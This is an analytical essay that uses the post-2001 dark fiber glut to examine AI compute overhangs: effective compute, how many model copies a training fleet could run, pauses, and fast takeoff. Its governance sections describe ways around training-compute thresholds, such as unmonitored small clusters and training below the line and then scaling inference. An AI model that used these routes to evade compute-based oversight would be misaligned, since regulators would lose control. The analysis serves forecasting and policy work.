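# What the post-2001 dark fiber glut suggests about AI compute overhangs and takeoff speed

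## Dark fiber, AI compute and the argument that links them

Dark fiber is installed optical fiber that is not connected to transmitting equipment. The best-known stock dates from 1997 to 2001, when telecommunications companies built far more long-distance capacity than their customers used. Some of the excess came from laying too much cable, but more came from new optical equipment that let each strand carry many times more traffic.

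In writing on artificial intelligence, "compute" means either the processing that AI chips do, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), or the stock of AI chips. Better algorithms reduce the operations an AI system needs for a given result, much as better optics reduced the fiber strands a carrier needed for a given amount of traffic. Some forecasters conclude that the world could build up a compute overhang, a reserve of computing power that somebody could quickly turn into stronger or more numerous AI systems. If they are right, very capable AI could arrive with less warning than current trends suggest, and governments could find it harder to control AI by controlling chips.

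Writers have already compared the AI buildout with telecoms. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, argues that AI data centers are scarce now but that companies will build more than they need, as they did with railroads and internet facilities. MacCarthy worries about the recession that could follow. Few writers have used the fiber case to examine in any detail what the surplus machines might then do.

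### What makes a fiber dark

To build a long-distance route, the builder first needs a right of way, which is permission to build along a strip of land such as the edge of a highway. The builder then buries conduit (empty pipe) there and pulls or blows cable through it. Each cable holds many strands of glass, and each strand can carry its own traffic. CTC's *Broadband Factors for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2021), a consultancy's report for California's utilities regulator, recommends at least 288 strands in a route's main cable, 432 or 864 near big cities, and two to six spare ducts for later growth. TeleGeography's *The Podcast Goes Dark! (Dark Fiber, That is)*, an interview from a telecoms research firm, contrasts the thousands of fibers in a conduit on land with the dozens of pairs in a submarine cable, where electric power limits the number.

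Dark fiber can't carry data until someone attaches electronics to it. CTC defines it as a segment of fiber without electronics on either end, and whoever leases the segment must supply them. *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, in Communications of the ACM, compares it to a housing development that has streets and sewers but no houses.

Owners can light a strand in stages. According to *An unsolved mystery*, a Laser Focus World trade article with figures up to the end of 2002, the owner first installs amplifiers and the optics for wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), which sends many signals down one strand at once, each on its own wavelength of light. These optics typically have slots for 8 to 40 channels. The owner then adds transmitter cards as traffic grows, as few as one at a time. A strand with 80 channels, each running at 10 gigabits per second, can carry 800 gigabits per second. Lit capacity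 is the part of that potential that has working equipment and can carry traffic now.

"Unused" can therefore mean that a strand has no equipment, that a lit strand has empty slots, or that a working channel carries little traffic. An article in the trade magazine Lightwave, *Is too much fiber not enough?*, warned that people kept confusing figures for these different quantities. Laser Focus World reports an estimate that only 10% of fibers carried traffic and that only 10% of the channels on those fibers were lit. If every strand had the same potential, the network was 90% dark counting strands and 99% unlit counting potential channels. The same confusion can arise with AI chips. A chip in a warehouse and an installed chip with no job are both idle compute, whereas a chip that works at half its top speed is inefficient rather than idle.

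Carriers had a sensible reason to lay strands that they did not yet need. Fiber is a small fraction of a system's cost, as Laser Focus World explains, and carriers spend much more on rights of way and digging. Once a trench is open, adding extra strands and empty ducts costs little and can save carriers from having to dig again. Andrew Odlyzko, a former AT&T researcher who tracked internet traffic through the boom, recalled in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a 2023 discussion on a network operators' mailing list, that carriers quite commonly put down four conduits and pulled fiber through one. A dark strand can therefore be a sound investment. Capacity is called stranded when it earns too little to repay its cost, which can happen even to a lit strand if the price of transmission falls far enough.

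### Training, inference and effective compute

AI developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of data, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train but only a few to run. A developer who has just finished a training run therefore has enough chips to run a great many copies of the model.

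Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Estimates for more recent systems show faster progress but vary a good deal. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, while Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

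Effective compute combines the chips and the algorithms in one number:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

Suppose that a developer's chips can do 100 units of computing a year and that training a certain model takes all 100. Over the next year better algorithms cut the requirement to a third, which is the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take from past trends. With the same chips the developer now has 300 units of effective compute. It can train three such models, or one model that would have needed 300 units by the old methods. If it also expands its physical compute 4.5-fold, their figure for the yearly growth of the largest training runs, it has 450 physical units and 1,350 effective ones. (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts that growth at 5-fold a year for leading language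 models since 2020.)

The developer could also train the old model again for 33 units and leave the other 67 idle. The argument that better algorithms create an overhang depends on how often developers collectively end up doing something like this.

Fiber capacity multiplies in the same way. In his December 2002 slides, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko calculated that US long-distance fiber mileage grew 5-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001 while WDM raised transmission capacity 100-fold, for a combined growth of about 500-fold. For the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown similarly multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get 7.5 million-fold. Better technology accounted for most of the growth in fiber capacity, whereas most of the growth in AI over those six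 years came from physical compute. Hernandez and Brown think 25-fold is an underestimate, however, because it leaves out the progress that made new abilities possible.

The AI multiplier is also less uniform than the formula implies. Earlier research estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing the main innovations one at a time. At small scales, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Further experiments suggest that most of the rest comes from algorithms whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. They also found that the measured gain depends heavily on the older algorithm used for comparison. An idle cluster of a few hundred chips therefore provides less effective compute per chip than the 22,000-fold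 estimate suggests.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, mainly covers an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The model's median estimate for that period is about three years, and Davidson guesses that superintelligence would follow in less than a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) produces a very wide range of outcomes. In some simulations AI goes from automating all AI research to superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalls until developers obtain more compute. A reserve of usable chips would matter most if progress stalled, because developers could use it without waiting for new factories and data centers.

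### The argument in four premises

Writers on AI defend different parts of the overhang argument, usually without mentioning fiber. The full argument needs the four premises below. Their combination into one argument is this report's reconstruction, and so is the choice of which evidence from the fiber record bears on each premise.

1. *Efficiency gains leave much compute unused.* Developers learn to get the same results from fewer operations, and demand does not grow fast enough to absorb the compute that this frees. The fiber record supports the premise if strands stayed dark because WDM had made them unnecessary, and counts against it if cheaper transmission soon attracted enough traffic to fill them.

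2. *The unused compute stays useful until someone wants it.* If carriers eventually lit the old strands, that is evidence for the premise, and if they passed them over in favor of newer fiber, it is evidence against. The answer may differ from one part of a network to another. Odlyzko observed in 2002 that the excess of optical and routing equipment was smaller than the excess of fiber, and that obsolescence was making it less of a problem.

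3. *Putting the unused compute to use makes capabilities jump.* AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* takes an overhang to exist to the extent that leading labs could raise their systems' capabilities quickly, especially by scaling up training. The Open Philanthropy model includes one way for this to happen. If the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's AI chips, developers can raise that share fast, and if the remaining distance to human-level AI is short, this alone could cover most of it. A burst of traffic or of new services soon after carriers lit their spare strands would be a precedent. Steady growth in the presence of abundant fiber would suggest that some other input was binding, meaning that its shortage limited output and more fiber added little.

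4. *The existence of unused compute weakens rules that work through compute.* The main example of such a rule is a training-compute threshold, which applies to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of compute. As algorithms improve, Barnett argues, regulators must keep lowering the threshold, and small clusters that nobody monitors become sufficient to train dangerous models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this erosion as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds a second route around the threshold: a developer can train a model below the line and then spend enough compute on running it to match models above the line. Fiber can offer only indirect evidence here. The worry gains some support if surplus strands passed cheaply to many new owners, and loses some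 if they stayed with a few companies that were easy to identify.

These premises can fail separately. If the first is false, better algorithms create no reserve, but overbuilding of the kind MacCarthy expects could still create one. A reserve could also undermine regulation without making capabilities jump. Two of the arguments above do not depend on idle chips. Barnett's point about thresholds holds even if every chip is busy, because it concerns how much compute a dangerous model requires. Davidson's fast route works by moving chips from other jobs to the largest training run.

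### What one historical case can establish

*What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?* (Gerring 2004) defines a case study as the intensive study of a single unit with the aim of generalizing to a larger set. The larger set here would be something like industries in which efficiency rose suddenly while the stock of equipment was large and growing. One case is enough to show that a mechanism is possible. If WDM left strands without a use, then efficiency gains can produce a surplus. One case can also supply rough magnitudes, such as how many years unused capacity kept its value.

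The fiber case may be most useful for showing conditions that the general argument leaves out. One is the high cost of digging, which led carriers to lay spare strands because glass was cheap by comparison. An AI chip is itself the expensive processing equipment, so it is more like the transmitter cards that carriers bought as they needed them. If large reserves tend to build up in whatever is cheap to add during construction, then the closest thing to dark fiber in AI may be spare floor space or power connections at data centers, and idle chips may stay rare.

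Studying the fiber boom in more detail won't show how likely AI is to follow the same path. People still discuss that boom because it ended in a glut, and the same is true of railroads, MacCarthy's other example. To estimate how often building booms leave a lasting surplus, we would also have to count the booms whose capacity customers quickly filled, which attract far less attention. The political scientists George and Bennett describe a method for comparing several historical cases by asking the same focused questions about each. The method was meant partly to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single analogy when they face something new.

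## What people mean by a compute overhang

The four premises all concern unused compute, but many people who worry about a compute overhang are thinking of chips that are already in use. "Compute overhang", "computing overhang" and "hardware overhang" have no agreed definitions, and writers use them for at least five different situations. The names in the table are only labels for telling those situations apart.

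| Name | An overhang exists if | Are the chips idle? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy overhang | enough hardware to run many copies already exists when the software for powerful AI arrives | Not necessarily |
| Scale-up overhang | developers could quickly make the largest training runs larger | Not necessarily |
| Pause overhang | hardware keeps improving while developers hold back, and they can use all of it when they resume | Not necessarily |
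| Algorithmic overhang | today's algorithms waste compute that better ones would exploit | Not necessarily |
| Idle-chip overhang | chips do no work because demand fell short | Yes |

### Software that arrives late

The copy overhang came out of a debate about whether fast computers would soon lead to human-level AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) began from several AI researchers' argument that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. They argued that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that software with human-level abilities would probably follow within another two. Sandberg's blog post about the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), noted that critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software, since people could have fast computers without knowing how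 to program a mind. The post added that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence.

Shulman and Sandberg then worked out what each side of this debate should expect, and concluded that human-level AI would have gradual effects if it came early and abrupt ones if it came late. If software is the easy part, somebody will build human-level AI as soon as the hardware is barely good enough, probably on one of the largest machines any project can afford. That would leave little computing power for more copies, and later progress could go only about as fast as hardware improves. If software is the hard part, hardware will keep improving for years after it could have run a human-level AI. When researchers find the right algorithms, they can then run many copies at once, or faster or bigger versions. Sandberg called this a "hardware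 overhang".

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described the same situation as a "computing overhang". They thought the copies could quickly outnumber humans and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. The *Computing Overhang* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, gives as its reference a 2012 chapter on intelligence explosions by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed cheap extra hardware among the reasons to expect a fast takeoff. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term most carefully, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while.

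*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, raises an obvious objection. If hardware is cheap and makes AI better, developers should already be using a lot of it before AI reaches human level. A large unused reserve would mean they had missed an easy improvement for years.

Events since 2010 mostly support the objection. The largest training runs have grown several-fold a year, and the most capable models tend to be the ones with the most training compute, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. Developers have not been leaving cheap hardware unused while they wait for an insight. This looks much more like the case in which Shulman and Sandberg expected few spare copies. However, their argument was about the cost of running an AI, and they did not allow for one that costs far more to train than to run.

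### How many copies a training fleet could run

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats training as a fixed cost. After a training run, any number of instances can use the same weights (the numbers inside a neural network) without further training. A developer can be short of chips throughout the run and still, as Barnett's estimates imply, have a copy overhang on the day it ends.

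Two common rules of thumb show how large it could be. Let *N* be the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2*N* operations. In training, the computer must also work out how to adjust every weight, which takes about another 4*N*. This gives:

training compute ≈ 6*ND*

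inference compute ≈ 2*N* per token

If the training run lasts *T* seconds, the fleet performs 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. To find how many tokens the same fleet could generate, divide by the cost of one token:

tokens per second ≈ (6*ND* / *T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* / *T*

The size of the model drops out. A larger model costs more to run, but it also took a larger fleet to train in the same time. (Some networks use only part of their weights on each token, and for those *N* counts only the part in use.)

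Suppose a fleet of chips trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The same fleet could then generate about 5.2 million tokens a second. That is enough to run some 520,000 copies day and night at 10 tokens a second each, or very roughly 450 words a minute. There can be more copies than chips because a group of chips that holds one set of weights can work on many conversations at once.

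The calculation assumes that inference uses the chips as fully as training does, which is probably false. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes that training runs achieve 40% of the chips' top speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes two stages of inference. Reading the input is limited mainly by how fast the chips can calculate, but generating new tokens is more often limited by how fast they can move data in and out of memory, which leaves much of their calculating power unused. If a fleet that achieved 40% in training managed only 10% in generation, it could run 130,000 copies rather than 520,000. The copies also need about 2*N* operations for each token they read, and a copy working through a large body of code or documents may read far more than it writes.

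Even the higher figure is far below what Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined. It would take more than 15,000 such fleets for the copies, at the same speed, to outnumber the world's roughly eight billion people. The hardware left over from a single training run is enough to run a workforce the size of a very large company's. That could still matter a great deal if the copies were good at AI research. It also undermines the either/or in AI Impacts' definition, because an AI can be extremely expensive to create without being rare.

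The owner could also run fewer copies and use more inference compute for each, for example by having each copy generate many candidate solutions and pick the best one, a method *GATE* describes. If each copy tried 100 solutions to every problem, the fleet could run about 5,200 copies instead of 520,000.

### Larger training runs, with or without a pause

A scale-up overhang can exist before anyone has built a human-level AI. It depends on how much larger developers could quickly make the biggest training run. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the term in nearly this sense, and the fast route in the Open Philanthropy model relies on this kind of overhang.

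One way to look for such an overhang is to compare the speed of the largest AI supercomputers with the speed that the largest training runs needed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* does this for industry supercomputers and reported training runs, calculating the speed each run needed from its compute, its length and the 40% assumption. If the supercomputers were much faster than the runs required, developers could train something larger without waiting for a new supercomputer to be built. The comparison is rough, because a developer may be able to link several sites for one run, and a supercomputer's owner may have promised most of it to customers.

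The answer also depends on what "quickly" means. Within weeks, a developer can only reassign chips it already controls. Within months, it may be able to rent or buy some from others, and over several years manufacturers can build new factories. The summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 6* includes the possibility that a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware. That is plausible for a project that starts on a few machines. But a company whose training run already uses a fifth of its chips can make the next run at most five times larger using only its own chips. If the largest runs grow about 4.5-fold a year, a fivefold jump would bring forward roughly one year's growth.

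Pauses can create a scale-up overhang, which people sometimes cite as an argument against them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the basic mechanism for a leading AI lab during a takeoff. The model assumes that the lab's stock of compute grows at the same rate however fast or slowly the lab develops its AI. The longer the lab takes to reach a given level of capability, the more compute it therefore has when it gets there. If the compute available for training doubled every six months during a two-year pause, the first run afterwards could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached that size in steps, with a chance to study the models in between.

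Whether a real pause would work like this depends on its terms. If companies could not use new chips for training, they might order fewer, and an agreement that also limited chip production would leave a smaller reserve. But if researchers kept looking for better algorithms in small experiments, an algorithmic overhang would build up alongside the hardware. A lab could also use some of the additional compute for safety research, which in the model makes further development less dangerous.

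### Better algorithms on old machines

LessWrong's entry uses "computing overhang" for a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example, from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, is a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. With the 2003 algorithms, computers of 1988 could therefore have solved the problem tens of thousands of times faster. This is one benchmark, and few problems have seen gains that large.

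Chess provides a more detailed case. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 LessWrong post, estimates how slow a computer could be and still reach Kasparov's level with a modern program, Stockfish 8. It draws on 10,000 simulated matches in which Stockfish, with varying limits on how many positions it could examine in a game, played slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. The post then uses old benchmarks to convert each limit into a processor speed and an approximate year.

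Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second, and an Intel 486 processor that went on sale in 1994 could run 70 million. With the right program, a desktop computer could have played at world-champion level three years before the supercomputer won. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 follow-up, reports that Stockfish would have had a rating of about 3,000 on a typical 1997 desktop computer. The original post puts the maximum overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

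The author estimates that the compute figures are off by perhaps 20%, and certainly by less than 50%, which is too little to affect a result of that size. The other assumptions are less certain. The author did not run the program on a real 486, and gave it the same memory at every speed, which may be more than very old machines had. The comparison also leaves out the computing used to develop Stockfish, and a programmer in 1994 would have needed a way to test the ideas as well as the ideas themselves.

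The modern program's advantage also shrank on the slowest machines, much as the gains Gundlach and colleagues measured in AI training were smaller at small scales. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that better network designs and training methods have steeper scaling laws, meaning each increase in compute improves performance more.

Some new algorithms can't run on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old processor, and larger networks may not run on such machines at all. Similarly, if an AI breakthrough needed much more memory per chip, part of the existing stock of chips couldn't be used for it.

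An algorithmic overhang is also hard to measure in advance. Nobody in 1994 could have said how well a 486 might play chess, because the programs that later showed it did not exist. Almost any computer could do more with some undiscovered method, so knowing that an algorithmic overhang exists doesn't help much in predicting the future. For a forecast, we need to know how likely someone is to find a much better method soon, and whether it would run on existing chips.

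### Idle capacity and reassignable capacity

Chips in use may still be reassignable, meaning that their owner could move them to other work, so a fleet with no idle chips can still be a large reserve. AI Impacts' definition allows for this, since it covers hardware that people could divert to running powerful AI.

An AI lab uses its compute to serve customers, develop stronger models and do safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that compute used for safety is unavailable for the other two. At full speed, the lab in *Agreements Have a Clock* puts 50% of its compute into developing stronger models and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. A hypothetical lab with this split might have 100,000 chips, all in use, with 20,000 of them devoted to its largest training run.

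The lab has a scale-up overhang because it could make that run two and a half times larger by stopping its other work on stronger models, or five times larger by also giving up serving customers and safety research. When the run finishes, its 20,000 chips can start running copies of the new model, which is a copy overhang. If a researcher finds a method that halves the compute required, the same chips can do twice as much training, so the lab also had an algorithmic overhang. The chips are busy throughout, so checking only whether they are in use would not reveal any of these overhangs.

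Idle chips are cheaper to use for a large training run than busy ones. Both require electricity and staff, but moving a busy chip also means giving up its current work. A lab that took chips away from customers would lose revenue and perhaps break contracts, so it would probably need to expect a lot from the larger training run. The reserve of busy chips may therefore be much smaller in practice than calculated, unless a developer thinks it is close to something extremely valuable.

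*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that chips training a model together must keep exchanging results, while chips serving different customers do not need close links. A training cluster can therefore switch to running copies fairly easily. Chips scattered over many small sites are harder to combine for one large training run, although better distributed training methods could change that. This also makes a copy overhang easier to use than a scale-up overhang of the same nominal size.

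The fiber glut corresponds to an overhang of idle chips, and WDM, which helped produce the glut, corresponds to an algorithmic gain. WDM added to the surplus only because traffic grew more slowly than potential capacity.

A carrier could do little with spare fiber until its customers wanted to send more traffic. When a better algorithm frees some of an AI developer's chips, the developer can use them to train a larger model or run more copies of a model for its own research, even if sales have stopped growing. It still has to pay for the chips, so a developer that depends on revenue from customers can't do this indefinitely.

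## How the fiber surplus arose, 1997 to 2001

The first WDM systems reached the market in 1996, when Internet traffic was growing faster than network engineers had ever seen. Congress passed a law that same year to open telephone markets to competition, and the building boom began in 1997. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that the boom and the bust make sense only in the context of both the technical and the regulatory changes.

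The glut supports the first premise of the overhang argument only so far as WDM, and not just overbuilding, left the fiber unused.

### How one strand came to carry many signals

A transmitter at one end of a fiber link sends flashes of laser light billions of times a second, and a detector at the other end turns them back into electrical pulses. Good fiber absorbs and scatters 4 to 5 percent of the light per kilometer (about 0.2 decibels), so only 1 percent is left after 100 kilometers.

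Before the 1990s, carriers dealt with fading signals by putting regenerators along the route. A regenerator detects the signal, converts it to electronic form and sends it on with another laser. Each one handles a single signal, so a carrier sending 16 signals down one strand would have had to separate them at every station, regenerate each in its own unit and combine them again.

The erbium-doped fiber amplifier, which researchers developed in the late 1980s, made most of that equipment unnecessary. It is a length of fiber containing erbium atoms. A separate laser feeds energy into the atoms, and a passing signal makes them release that energy as more light at the same wavelength. Because the amplifier doesn't decode the signals, it can strengthen all those within its range of wavelengths at once.

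In WDM, each signal has its own laser, tuned to a slightly different wavelength. A multiplexer merges the beams into one strand, and the amplifiers along the route boost them together. At the far end, another device splits the light by wavelength, much as a prism does, and sends each signal to its own detector. On a hypothetical route with ten stations, 16 signals in one direction would once have needed 160 regenerators, but with WDM they need only ten amplifiers.

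A fiber strand's capacity is the number of channels it carries multiplied by the speed of each. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* recounts that the equipment maker Ciena fitted 16 channels into an erbium amplifier's range in 1996. The fastest commercial channels still ran at 2.5 gigabits per second in early 1998, so 16 of them could carry 40 gigabits per second. Lucent was then promising 40 channels at 10 gigabits per second each by the end of the year, for a total of 400 gigabits per second. Lightwave reported that by 2002 the carrier Broadwing had a national backbone designed for 80 channels per strand, each running at 10 gigabits per second.

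This upgrade was difficult on some strands. Different wavelengths travel through glass at slightly different speeds, so pulses spread out and overlap, especially at higher data rates. On standard fiber, a 10-gigabit signal could travel only about 60 kilometers before the carrier had to correct the spreading. Some carriers had installed a special fiber that nearly eliminated the problem for a single channel, but it turned out to work poorly with WDM because neighboring channels mixed and interfered with each other.

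### Supply up 500-fold, demand up 4-fold

According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, potential long-distance capacity grew 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew only about 4-fold. The capacity growth combined a 5-fold increase in fiber miles with a 100-fold increase from WDM.

Since the two supply factors multiply, the natural way to compare their contributions is by their logarithms:

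log 100 ÷ log 500 = 2.00 ÷ 2.70 ≈ 0.74

About three quarters of the growth in supply therefore came from better equipment and one quarter from more fiber. The result is starker if we take each factor alone. With five times the fiber and no WDM, supply would have slightly outgrown demand. With WDM and no new fiber at all, it would have grown 25 times as much as demand. (This assumes that demand would have been the same in each case, although without WDM transmission would have cost more and customers might have bought less of it.)

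Odlyzko's figure for demand is easy to rebuild from his starting shares and growth rates. At the end of 1997 the Internet had 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing 100% a year. Private lines, which companies lease for their own use, had 45% together with similar business data services, and were growing 40% a year. The voice network had the other 45% and was growing 10% a year. After four years, as a multiple of total demand in 1997:

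0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 1.60 + 1.73 + 0.66 ≈ 4.0

The Internet grew 16-fold, but it started so small that total demand only quadrupled.

The shares come from Coffman and Odlyzko's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, which estimates that private lines grew only 15% to 20% a year while other business data services doubled every year. At those rates, total growth is about 3.7-fold. The paper also estimates traffic in bytes. Voice has a much larger share by that measure, because telephone companies kept their lines fuller than data networks did, and total growth is only about 2.6-fold.

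The Internet's growth rate is the least certain input. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* uses "doubling" for anything from 70% to 150% a year, so total demand would have grown between 3.2-fold and 6.3-fold. The consultancy RHK thought Internet traffic was growing 200% a year. If it had grown that fast for all four years, total demand would have risen about 10-fold, still a fiftieth of the rise in potential capacity. *Growth in the "New Economy"* (Galbi 2000), by an economist at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), likewise found that the growth of bandwidth in use had not significantly accelerated in the second half of the 1990s.

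The figure of 500 is rougher than the figure of 4, but its fiber component looks about right. Kraushaar's FCC survey, *Fiber Deployment Update*, counted 2.95 million miles of long-distance fiber at the end of 1996. Figures from the research firm KMI, reported in Laser Focus World, imply about 24 million miles at the end of 2001. That 8-fold rise over five years is consistent with a 5-fold rise in the last four.

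The 100-fold gain per strand depends more on the assumed starting point. Upgrading from a single 2.5-gigabit channel to 80 channels of 10 gigabits raised a strand's capacity 320-fold, but a strand that already had Ciena's 16 channels gained only 20-fold. If 20 were the right average, potential capacity would have grown 100-fold, and WDM would account for about two thirds of the growth. Supply would still have grown 25 times as much as demand.

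Potential capacity is also what the fiber could carry if every strand had the latest equipment, and no carrier equipped all its strands that way. Most of the 500-fold increase was capacity that carriers could have added by buying lasers and amplifiers for fiber they had already bought, but didn't.

### "Doubling every 100 days"

Many people in the industry believed that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, it would have grown about 25,000-fold over four years. Because the Internet started at a tenth of total bandwidth, total demand would have risen about 2,500-fold, five times as much as potential capacity did. Anyone who trusted the statistic could conclude that carriers were building too little. Even a doubling every four months would have raised demand about 410-fold, nearly enough to match the new supply.

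Another mistake, according to Odlyzko's slides, was to apply the Internet's growth rate to the whole network. Applying even the true rate this way gives a 16-fold rise in demand rather than a 4-fold one.

The claim had once been roughly true. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that traffic on the Internet's US backbones (the long-distance links between its regional parts) rose about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, as web browsers brought in millions of new users. In 1997 growth fell back to about 100% a year, its rate in the early 1990s.

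Accounts of the statistic's origin differ in detail, but all trace it to WorldCom, the telecommunications company that owned the large Internet carrier UUNet. Hecht mentions a 1996 WorldCom report, while Laser Focus World cites an industry association that traced the claim to a WorldCom press release of February 1997. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a September 2002 Wall Street Journal article, points to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell. The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in April 1998, and so did the FCC. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both agencies.

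WorldCom officials told Dreazen that the number had referred to the capacity of the company's own backbone. The record mostly supports this, at least for the later years. Odlyzko (2010), in the mailing-list thread *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, concluded that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, the executive in charge of WorldCom's Internet business, had mostly been talking about UUNet's capacity, while the press and public took them to mean all Internet traffic. When the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic at a 1998 conference, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed the difference. Another participant in the thread remembered the claim as being about UUNet's traffic, but even then it would have described only one company, which was gaining market share.

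The difference between capacity and traffic was large. Coluccio (2010), replying in the same thread, quotes Odlyzko's list of O'Dell's statements. In one from late 2000, O'Dell said that each year traffic was doubling and capacity was growing 8-fold. If both were true of one network, the share of its capacity in use would fall by three quarters every year. Coluccio adds that some carriers expanded at 20% use and others at 90%, so even someone with a full list of their equipment could not have worked out their traffic.

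Simple arithmetic could have shown that Internet traffic was not doubling every three months. *Internet growth* starts from the 15 terabytes a month that the Internet backbone carried at the end of 1994 and applies that growth rate until the end of 2000, which gives about 240 million terabytes a month. Divided among 500 million users, a generous estimate, that is 1.5 million bits per second for each user, day and night. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

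Plenty of engineers knew that the claim was false, but *Internet growth* reports that James Crowe, who ran the carrier Level 3, cited it to financial analysts in late 2000 as proof that fiber supply could not keep up with demand. Hecht says the error lasted so long partly because carriers treated traffic data as trade secrets after the 1984 breakup of AT&T, which had published its data when it was a monopoly and needed regulators to approve its expansion.

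Odlyzko's *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, which collects replies from network engineers, adds some less creditable reasons. Veterans didn't want to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful inside companies, since nobody examined expansion plans closely if Internet traffic was growing that fast. In late 2000 Odlyzko told AT&T's Internet unit that total traffic was only doubling each year. The unit's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so it was gaining market share rather than losing it. Many people at the meeting seemed disappointed. Saying that they were losing share had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

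### Whether spare capacity created its own traffic

A carrier that knew the true growth rate could still expect to fill its fiber if it believed that cheap bandwidth would lead to new uses. In 1998 the stock analyst Jack Grubman, quoted by Dreazen, compared bandwidth to an attic, saying "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used." If that were generally true, the first premise of the overhang argument would be false.

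*Internet growth* includes a good test case, the link to the United States used by SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. The link was expensive and often congested, so one would expect pent-up demand. In December 1998 its operators tripled its capacity, from 8 to 24 megabits per second, and traffic growth rose only slightly and briefly. In the second half of 2000 they raised capacity from 64 to 310 megabits per second in two steps, and traffic kept growing at about its usual rate. Between May 1996 and February 2001 traffic grew 88% a year and capacity 165%, which compounds to roughly a 20-fold rise in traffic and a 100-fold rise in capacity.

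The link is only one case, and its university users may have been less sensitive to price than businesses or households. There is also evidence that a shortage of capacity held traffic back at the start of the boom. Several engineers told Odlyzko that traffic growth had slowed in 1997 partly because manufacturers and local telephone companies could not supply equipment and lines fast enough. Coffman and Odlyzko noted that getting a 45-megabit private line took close to a year. Capacity then grew rapidly in 1997 and 1998, which made the 100-day story easier to believe.

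A shortage can therefore suppress demand, but a surplus won't necessarily create it as quickly. Most home users in 2000 still connected by modem, and spare fiber between cities didn't make their modems faster. *Internet growth* predicts that cheaper capacity will stimulate new uses over time, but notes that new products usually take about a decade to spread widely, even on the Internet.

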